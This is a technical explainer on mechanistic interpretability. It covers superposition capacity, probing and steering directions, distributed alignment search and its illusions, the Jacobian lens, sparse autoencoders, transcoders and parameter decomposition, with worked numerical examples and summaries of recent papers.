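Sparse optimisation can work with a width of about k × log(m/k). It searches for the sparsest set of feature values that would produce h, rather than reading each feature separately. In practice it usually minimises the sum of the values' absolute sizes, because that is easier to compute. In the triangle with the first two features active, the non-negative values that produce h are (1, 1, 0) and any list made by adding the same positive amount to all three entries. The correct answer, (1, 1, 0), has the smallest sum, whereas the separate readings gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

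The gap between k² and k arises because a linear probe responds in the same way to an overlapping feature whether or not there is other evidence that the feature is present. Sparse optimisation fits all the features together, so it can attribute part of a reading to one feature and stop counting it as evidence for another. Its guarantee requires that the decoder know the directions and that they remain distinguishable when many are combined. Random directions usually remain distinguishable, but the triangle's do not, so the features cannot be recovered when all three are active.

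### When hundreds of features are active

The k² result guarantees an accurate reading for every combination of k features, including the one in which all the errors add up. That combination may rarely or never occur in a network. Vompa considers a weaker guarantee, in which the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random. The errors then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows roughly as the square root of k. A width proportional to k × log m is then enough for linear readings of all the features to succeed with high probability.

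For a million features with 200 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 31,000 dimensions. That is far fewer than 9 million, but still several times as many as a 4,096-dimensional layer has. For a layer of that width, the formula allows about 26 active features.

If 200 features were active anyway, with random directions and active values of 1, the typical interference in each reading would be the square root of 200/4,096, or about 0.22. Nearly all the active features would still read above 0.5, but so would roughly 1.2 percent of the million absent features, giving about 12,000 false alarms for 200 real features. A next-layer neuron that depends on only one of these features would usually read it correctly, but a list of all the active features made from separate linear readings would be mostly wrong.

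The lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because its proof requires m, the number of features, to exceed 5k³ divided by the square of the permitted error, which is 160 million here. They were mainly interested in values of k up to about the logarithm of m, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

If a network of this width does keep hundreds of features active, it could cope by giving features that occur together less overlap than random directions would have, by tolerating errors in features that matter little for the prediction, or by correcting its readings over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such repeated correction, but the proof doesn't show that trained ones do.

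### What carries over to trained networks

The capacity results show that suitable arrangements exist, but don't guarantee that training finds one. They also take m and k as given, while for a trained network both are unknown because nobody has a complete list of its features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks, whose features differ in importance and frequency and occur together in complicated patterns.

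There is some indirect evidence of superposition in language models. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which strong superposition makes the prediction error fall in proportion to one over the layer's width. In a fit to several openly available language models, the error fell in proportion to one over the width to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But the comparison treats each token as a feature and covers overlaps only in the final step, where the model scores tokens. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar exponent.

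These theorems show that a decoder can read features when it is given their directions, but a researcher starts with activation vectors and has to estimate the directions. Shi and colleagues stress that reconstructing activations accurately is not enough to identify the directions, because different sets of directions can account for the same data. They also point out that computing new features from overlapping ones can require much more width than storing them. Finally, they note that some quantities in language models vary along curves or span several dimensions, so a single direction does not fully describe them.

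## How is a direction found for a concept named in advance?

Estimating a direction is easiest when the researcher already knows which concept to look for and can label examples of it. For instance, photographs with and without dogs give two groups of activation vectors to compare. Several methods can compute a direction from these groups, but they optimise different things, so they can produce different directions no matter how many examples the researcher collects.

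### Difference in means and the linear probe

The simplest method averages the activation vectors of the examples with the concept, does the same for the examples without it, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, called the difference in means, depends only on the two averages, whereas the weights of a linear probe also depend on how widely the examples are spread around them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its average activation is (0, 0) for photographs without a dog and (1, 1) for photographs with one. Within each group the neurons vary independently, neuron 1 with a variance of 1 and neuron 2 with a variance of 4. The difference in means is (1, 1). If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier divides each neuron's difference by that neuron's variance, which gives the direction (1, 0.25). This is about 31 degrees from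 the difference in means. When neurons are correlated, the classifier instead multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the neurons' covariance matrix.

The direction (1, 0.25) is better for reading. With equally large groups and a threshold halfway between their averages, it classifies 71 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 67 percent for (1, 1), because it gives less weight to neuron 2, which is noisy.

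Steering needs a different direction from the probe's (1, 0.25). To turn the average activation without a dog into the average activation with one, we have to add (1, 1). Adding the probe's direction once leaves neuron 2 short by 0.75, while adding it four times gets neuron 2 right but raises neuron 1 to 4. The probe gives neuron 2 a low weight because that neuron is noisy, even though a dog raises both neurons equally.

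*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Haufe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that the weights that detect a signal need not reflect that signal alone. We can undo the distortion in the example by multiplying each probe weight by its neuron's variance, which turns (1, 0.25) back into (1, 1).

The difference in means may not be the right direction for steering either. If the photographs with dogs also contain more grass, the difference includes grass, and steering along it adds grass too. The later layers might also depend only on neuron 1, in which case steering a given distance along (1, 0.25) has more effect than steering the same distance along (1, 1).

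AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found the pattern from the example in a large comparison of methods, covering 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Difference in means and linear probes detected the concepts about equally well. Each gave a text with the concept a higher reading than a text without it about 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when the directions were used for steering, difference in means scored 0.24 and probes scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2.

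### Deriving a steering direction from a probe

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) shows how to reconcile the two kinds of direction in the last layer. In that layer, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" serves as a probe for male versus female.

Suppose this difference, "king" minus "queen", is (1, 0), and "king" minus "roi", which separates English from French, is (0.5, 0.87). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log probability ratio of "king" to "queen" by 1. It also raises the log ratio of "king" to "roi" by 0.5, so the model becomes more likely to write in English, an unintended side effect. Adding (1, −0.58) instead has the same effect on the first ratio and none on the second.

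The trouble arises because the two differences overlap. Their ordinary dot product is 0.5, even though a text can vary in one concept without the other. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a "causal inner product", which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. To compute it, they multiply one of the vectors by a matrix before taking the dot product. The same matrix converts the probe direction into the steering direction, so the two represent one concept even though their entries differ.

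The matrix is the inverse covariance of the token vectors across the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary consisted only of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", with the differences above, this matrix would turn (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −0.58), as required. Concepts don't combine so neatly in a real vocabulary, and the choice of matrix relies on the assumption that independent concepts are uncorrelated across tokens.

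*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) disputes the broader idea that researchers can make independent concepts perpendicular and then control one without disturbing the others. It treats the difference between two representations as a mixture of several overlapping concepts whose geometry varies between inputs. If that is right, no single matrix will give a steering direction that works equally well on every input, which would help explain why steering results are hard to predict.

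### Concept activation vectors

A probe may read information that the network does not use, so Shi and colleagues place the evidence from a successful probe near the bottom of their six-level scale of claims about features. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues made an early attempt to go further in 2018 with the concept activation vector. To study stripes, they trained a linear probe to tell striped images from random ones and took its direction as the vector. They then tested whether a very small push in this direction would raise a classifier's "zebra" score by computing the derivative of the score along the direction. They did this for many photographs of zebras and reported the share for which the derivative was positive.

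Any direction will have some effect on the score, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with random images in place of the striped ones. They accepted a result only if it differed significantly from these controls. The test measures the causal effect of only very small changes along the direction, so it can't show what happens when an experimenter removes the stripes altogether.

Researchers still use concept activation vectors. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies them to systems that grade people speaking a second language. According to the paper, superposition weakens the assumption of one direction per concept in larger models. The paper therefore also trains the probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder and converts the result back into a direction in activation space.

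Pushing activations further along a direction can fail to control a model's output even when the concept is easy to read from the activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable direction in a Gemma model that did not control the model's numerical answers, although the experiment steered only at layer 18 and the last token position.

### Fitting a direction by intervention

A researcher can search directly for a direction that has the expected effect when manipulated, instead of finding a direction first and testing it afterwards. Geiger, Wu and colleagues published such a method, distributed alignment search, in 2023. It starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate step in the computation, for example that a language model computes whether a subject is singular or plural before it selects a verb.

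To test whether a candidate direction represents the subject's number (singular or plural), we run the model on "The parent" and on "The parents". We replace the first activation's component along the direction with the second's, and leave everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. This is called patching. If the direction does represent number, the model should now continue "The parent" with "are". Gradient descent adjusts the direction over many such pairs so that the patch has the expected effect as often as possible. The method can also fit several perpendicular directions together, which span a subspace.

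A direction that passes this test may still play no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explained how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In an example with two neurons, neuron 1 is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the later layers do not use it. Neuron 2 is 0 for every normal input, but a positive value would make "are" more likely. The model gets its answer in some other way.

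Patching neuron 1 does nothing because no later computation uses it, and patching neuron 2 does nothing because its value is 0 in both runs. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71), however, changes the output. The singular activation (−1, 0) has a reading of −0.71 along this direction, and the plural activation (1, 0) has a reading of 0.71. Replacing the singular reading with the plural one adds (1, 1) to the singular activation, giving (0, 1). Neuron 2 is now active, and the model favours "are". The patch used information from a neuron with no influence on the output to activate a normally dormant pathway. A search that rewards only the final effect could easily select this direction.

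Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the later weights' output and patching again. In the toy layer this leaves only neuron 2, and the effect disappears. In real language models, they found directions that worked through dormant pathways, both in a task about identifying the right name in a sentence and in factual recall. For the first task, they also found a subspace that passed this test, located where earlier work on the model's circuit had led them to expect one.

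Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They said the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject good directions. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. It is therefore unclear how common these illusions are, but the toy layer shows that one can occur even when a patch succeeds.

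Even a direction that the model uses may represent something other than the concept the researcher intended. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applies distributed alignment search to three language models that judge whether arithmetic statements are correct. The search found a subspace for "arithmetic truth" that could steer wrong answers towards right ones. But on new examples, a probe of this subspace predicted the model's answer perfectly and the true answer no better than chance. The subspace contained the model's verdict, which patching can change whether or not it is true.

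Researchers who look for a concept in only one format can also mistake a direction specific to that format for the model's general representation of the concept. A function vector is a direction, extracted from a prompt with worked examples, that makes a model carry out the same task on other prompts. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors extracted from open-ended questions are nearly perpendicular to those extracted from multiple-choice questions for the same concept. Each makes the model carry out the task in its own format, so neither is the general representation.

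### Labelled directions against dictionary latents

A researcher who has a sparse autoencoder can instead look for a latent whose description matches the concept. In AxBench, latents chosen by their automatic descriptions gave a higher reading to text with the concept than to text without it about 70 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for difference in means. In steering, these latents scored 0.17 and difference in means scored 0.24, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

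Poor descriptions explain much of the gap in detection. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latents, the detection figure rose to about 92 percent, but the steering score didn't improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by choosing latents more carefully. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B whose activity predicted the topic tags that users had put on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They removed latents with little estimated influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents.

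The selected latents came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but scored below prompting. This shows that some latents are good steering directions, but not that a dictionary has one for every concept a researcher might name, because the procedure keeps only concepts with a well-matched latent.

Sparse autoencoder latents have added little to ordinary probes when the goal is only to detect a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. Probes on latents did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results.

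A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion that year in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested methods of detecting harmful intent in prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The best single latent did much worse. A probe on about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in its training data, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority partly because of these results.

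If labelled directions and latents captured the same concepts, a steering vector for a concept should break down into the latents for that concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, with four steering methods and five layers. The matching latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 percent of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Gradient training produced the steering vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, and these were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts.

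Steering vectors may work without representing the concepts they are named for, but the test could also fail because of the autoencoder. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that a sparse autoencoder builds vectors by adding non-negative amounts of its directions. A vector that steers from English to French may include a negative amount of "English", which such a sum can't express directly. The autoencoder was also trained on activations, while a steering vector is often a difference between activations and may look nothing like them. The same paper describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing apparently irrelevant latents sometimes improved steering, so at least some of the latents in these decompositions don't belong there.

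A good steering vector may also miss the one latent that counts as correct because the latent's description is wrong or because the dictionary divides the concept among many latents. The low recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the two methods don't match as one might hope, but weak evidence about which of them is responsible for the mismatch.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids part of the problem by training an autoencoder on the steering vectors themselves, although someone still has to work out what the learned directions mean. The autoencoder leaves out the constant that autoencoders normally add, so each reconstruction is only a sum of those directions.

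### Directions defined by their effect on the output

If a concept has its own token in the model's vocabulary, its direction can be found without labelled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) defines a direction for each token by how activations in a given layer influence the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

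A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position changes the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. For small enough changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes influences specific to one context. They then multiply the average by the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into token scores. Each row of the product is a direction for one token, such as "spider", in the layer where the change was made.

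An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the token scores directly to earlier layers, as if directions kept their meaning throughout the network. The "tuned lens" learns a conversion for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's output from the activation. Neel Nanda, in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), explains that this gives different directions from the Jacobian's because a prediction can draw on anything that usually accompanies basketball in the rest of the computation. The Jacobian shows only what the model would be more likely to say if the activation contained slightly more of "basketball".

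The J-lens has more directions than the layer has dimensions, so an activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 directions in a sum, with non-negative amounts of each. Such sums never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors to represent named concepts, using the activations after "Tell me about" followed by the concept. Even in these vectors, the J-lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

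The small J-lens part of a concept vector had a large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping two items along the J-lens part of their concept vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping them along the remaining part, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5 percent. The variance along a direction is evidently a poor guide to the direction's influence on the output.

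Some of this follows from the definition, since the method selects directions that make the model more likely to say a word. Experiments on intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out are more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer.

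Across 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the "ant" direction simply contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

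The influence of a J-lens direction depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some way other than the J-lens direction.

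Independent researchers have so far replicated only some of the results. Nanda and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and found a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to their errors or to a less capable model. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. This is the opposite of the desired result, although Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris were too closely related.

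The evidence for simple steering is stronger. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 300 words in each of 19 open models. In 18 of them, steering toward a word halfway through the network made it the top candidate for 92 to 100 percent of the words. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52 percent of the words at the halfway point but almost 99 percent at a later layer. These tests support the claim that J-lens directions make a model say particular words, but they don't examine whether models reason with those directions.

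Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a modified lens reads intermediate concepts more accurately. The basic lens can read only concepts that have their own token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's group found that these tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, and that steering against them made it miss puns and rhymes more often. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar directions, but a lens limited to single English tokens would not find them.

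## How are directions found without naming the concepts first?

Labelled examples and lists of tokens lead only to concepts that somebody has already named. Unsupervised methods start from a large collection of unlabelled activation vectors. They still need a criterion for choosing between directions, and each method bases its criterion on an assumption about how features appear in the activations.

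### Variance, parts and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) selects directions by their variance, on the assumption that high-variance directions are the useful ones. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. A layer with m dimensions therefore has at most m components. Shi and colleagues point out that if the layer holds more than m features, the features cannot each have their own component.

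PCA can fail to find the feature directions even with two features in two dimensions. Suppose again that "happy" lies along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.5, 0.87), and that their values vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The variance along any direction is then the sum of its squared dot products with the two feature directions. Along either feature it is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, but along (0.87, 0.5), halfway between them, it is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. PCA therefore picks the halfway direction first and the perpendicular direction (−0.5, 0.87) second, and neither is a feature direction.

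Variances and correlations aren't enough to identify the features, because different sets of features can produce the same ones. For example, two perpendicular features along PCA's components, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, would produce the same variances and correlations as "happy" and "cat". With three equally variable features 120 degrees apart, the variance is the same along every direction in the plane, so PCA can't distinguish the features' directions from any others.

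Non-negative matrix factorisation assumes that activations are made of parts that only add. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied it to GoogLeNet, one photograph at a time. The method approximates the activations at all positions in the photograph with a few groups, each with a fixed mixture of neurons and a strength at every position. PCA can rebuild an activation by adding too much of one component and subtracting the excess with another. Non-negative groups can't cancel like this, so each has to resemble something in the photograph. The article reports that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups found without the constraint, but this was an impression, not a measurement. The groups are also computed separately for each image, so they don't provide one set of directions for the whole layer.

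Clustering assumes that inputs with the same feature have activation vectors close together. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They grouped the images' activation vectors by distance and averaged each group to get a direction. For one neuron that responded to both apples and sports, this gave a separate direction for each. Another neuron responded to underwater scenes, and whether scuba divers got their own direction depended on how close the vectors in a group had to be.

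Eight participants tried to spot an image that did not belong among images with high readings along the same direction, and they always succeeded. But the test used only images with high readings, so the same objection applies as for the patterns in BERT. Like the difference in means, an average also picks up anything else the images in a group share.

### Few directions at a time

Sparse coding assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. This assumption solves the problem with "happy" and "cat". If each is present in one text in a hundred, independently of the other, then only one text in 10,000 contains both. Nearly all the activations that aren't zero lie along (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.87), so a method that rebuilds each activation from as few directions as possible will find those two. PCA would still find the direction between them. Sparse coding can also find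 more directions than the layer has dimensions, because each activation uses only a few of them.

Olshausen and Field proposed this idea in the 1990s to explain how the brain's visual cortex represents images. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues applied a non-negative version to word vectors. In the standard test for such directions, people try to find an intruder among words that otherwise have high readings along one direction. Precision was 92 percent for the sparse directions and 46 percent for directions from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The two sets predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the sparse directions seem to have contained similar information in a form that people could interpret more easily.

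### The sparse autoencoder

Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for every activation vector, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one step, the encoder, which computes an activation for each latent:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here h is the activation vector, eᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights, and bᵢ is its bias. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, scaled by their activations, along with a constant vector c:

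ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions over a very large number of activation vectors to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling the length of every direction. The researcher chooses the number of latents, n, which is called the dictionary size.

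Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary has three latents, and c is zero. The activation is h = (2.6, 0.8), which is 2 times the first latent's direction plus 1 times the second's. Each latent has a bias of −0.1.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder weights | Dot product with h | Latent activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0.9 |
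| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 0.72). It misses h by (0.16, 0.08), a squared error of 0.032. If λ is 0.4, the total loss is 0.032 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.152. An exact reconstruction, with activations of 2 and 1, would have no error, but its penalty would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training therefore leads to the reconstruction that is slightly too small, a bias researchers call shrinkage.

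TopK autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest encoder outputs and set the others to zero. In the example, with k = 2 and no biases, the latents would have activations of 2 and 1 and the reconstruction would be exact. A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, even if some tokens need more than others. Shi and colleagues describe two alternatives that let the number vary. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

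All of these encoders compute one dot product per latent, so interference can cause errors that a full search would avoid. The usual defence is that the network itself may be unable to use information that takes a long search to extract. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers who made this argument did not test it.

Training produces directions without names, so researchers have to describe each latent from the inputs that activate it and then check the description. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched the description of each of four latents. When a latent was strongly active, the text nearly always matched its description. Weaker activations matched less closely. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded a little to similar bridges and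 other tourist attractions. The team chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't show how well descriptions fit latents in general. The researchers also changed latents' activations to see whether the output of the model they were studying changed in a related way.

### From GoogLeNet to Claude 3 Sonnet

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many latents as there were neurons. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that respond to curves at particular angles, but they found none for some angles. Several latents respond to curves at the missing angles. GoogLeNet evidently represents those curves along mixtures of neurons, which explains why people who looked at one neuron at a time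 had missed them.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent activated less and the other two activated more, so the double-curve latent was probably an artefact of the penalty's strength. To describe latents, Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation instead of using only the images that activated a latent most, which addresses the objection based on BERT.

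The paper is, by its own description, a very early report, and it gives examples but no rates. It doesn't report how much variance the dictionaries explained or how many latents were active at once. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), still listed automated descriptions and a display of all the latents as future work. The network that prompted the question in 2017 therefore has many new candidate directions but no complete catalogue.

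Templeton and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training three dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text.

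Much of the larger dictionaries' capacity went unused. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of latents never became active in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million active latents.

The count of up to 300 active latents per token is consistent with the 2017 article's remark that hundreds of directions interact. But the count depends on the λ that the team chose, and the reconstruction left out as much as 35 percent of the variance, so it doesn't measure how many features Claude 3 Sonnet uses. Dictionary size is no better as a count of features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with a warning that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

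Both sets of results are now more than two years old. The largest examples in Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey are still the 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, the latter with 16 million latents. Training dead latents to reconstruct what the others had missed helped cut their share of the GPT-4 dictionary to 7 percent.

The best dictionary depends on the test. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, so general concepts keep their own latents instead of being divided among specific ones. SAEBench compared more than 200 dictionaries across seven designs. At 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design led on five of eight measures but was only average at reconstructing activations with few latents.

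### Structure in the data and structure in the network

All of these methods look at one layer's activations in isolation. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that this approach is likely to find "features of the activations" instead of the features the network computes with.

Activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every training example lies on a complicated curve. The network may treat x and y as unrelated, but its activations will still trace out some version of the curve. A sparse autoencoder would assign latents to segments of the curve, and people could describe those latents even though the network never uses it.

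Sparsity may also favour the wrong units. For example, a layer might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. If "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty on a red square is 2λ with a separate latent for each, but only 1.41λ with a single "red square" latent, which has an activation of 1.41. An autoencoder with four latents will therefore learn the four combinations rather than the two colours and two shapes.

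Autoencoders don't always learn combinations. If three latents from each of two families were usually active together, describing them would take nine combination latents but only six separate ones, so a well-tuned autoencoder would learn the separate ones. But in both cases the autoencoder learns the set that gives the sparser description, and the later layers could be using the other set.

Activations can also vary along directions that are only by-products of computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine ten neurons that jointly approximate x². The next layer uses only the one direction in this ten-dimensional space that gives x². The activations vary along other directions too, and we can't tell from the activations alone which one the next layer uses. We could easily find it from the next layer's weights.

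Commenters on the post objected that researchers can intervene on a latent to see whether the network uses it. Some also argued that knowing a network represents "red square" is valuable even if the network handles red and square separately, since the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together reveal the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same could be said of neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. They argued that if we have to work out the network's units from its later computations, decomposing the activations hasn't found those units. Their examples are hypothetical, and they accept that their argument isn't conclusive.

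Training on squared error can produce an autoencoder that uses hundreds of latents for something with little influence on the network's output, as in a case study of a trained network described by Shi and colleagues. An ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction with high variance, while another, trained mainly to preserve the network's output, had two. Replacing the readings along that direction with readings from other inputs barely changed the output after the first token.

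### Transcoders

Chughtai and Bushnaq's remedy is to give the method more information about what the network does. A transcoder does this for an MLP by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. It otherwise has the same form as a sparse autoencoder. Each latent therefore has two directions, one that it reads from the input and one that it adds to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

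The two directions make it easier to trace how latents influence each other. Suppose a latent has activation z and writes along d, and an active latent in a later layer has encoder weights e. The first latent's direct contribution to the second is z × (d · e), and d · e is the same for every input. Researchers build circuit graphs from such connections. But the formula describes the transcoder, and it applies to the network only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately.

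Transcoders address only part of the argument. They don't have to reproduce by-products that never reach the MLP's output, but they can still learn "red square" instead of "red" and "square", or pick up curves that exist only in the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed with a commenter that ordinary transcoders have problems like these, as ordinary autoencoders do.

It isn't clear that transcoders are more accurate than sparse autoencoders either. Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders matched or beat them on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but the Gemma Scope team found transcoders strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that differences in tuning could explain the disagreement.

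### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which fully define the network's computation. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece consists of two vectors, v and u, and turns an activation h into (v · h)u. It reads along v and writes along u, so splitting the weights also selects directions based on how the network uses them.

A matrix can be written as a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, and the method is designed to find one in which few pieces are needed for each input. The first version was slow to run and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation by weakening random combinations of pieces during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then added an adversary that searches for the most damaging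 combinations, in a method called VPD.

For each token, VPD assigns every piece an importance between 0 and 1. The adversary may weaken a piece to any level between its importance and full strength, and the model's output should hardly change. Weakening or completely removing any combination of pieces with importance 0 must therefore have little effect on the output.

This rule makes VPD less likely to produce artificially narrow pieces. Suppose it replaced one broad piece with fifty specialised copies and marked only one as important for each input. The output would be right with the other 49 removed, but restoring some of them would add their contributions and make it wrong.

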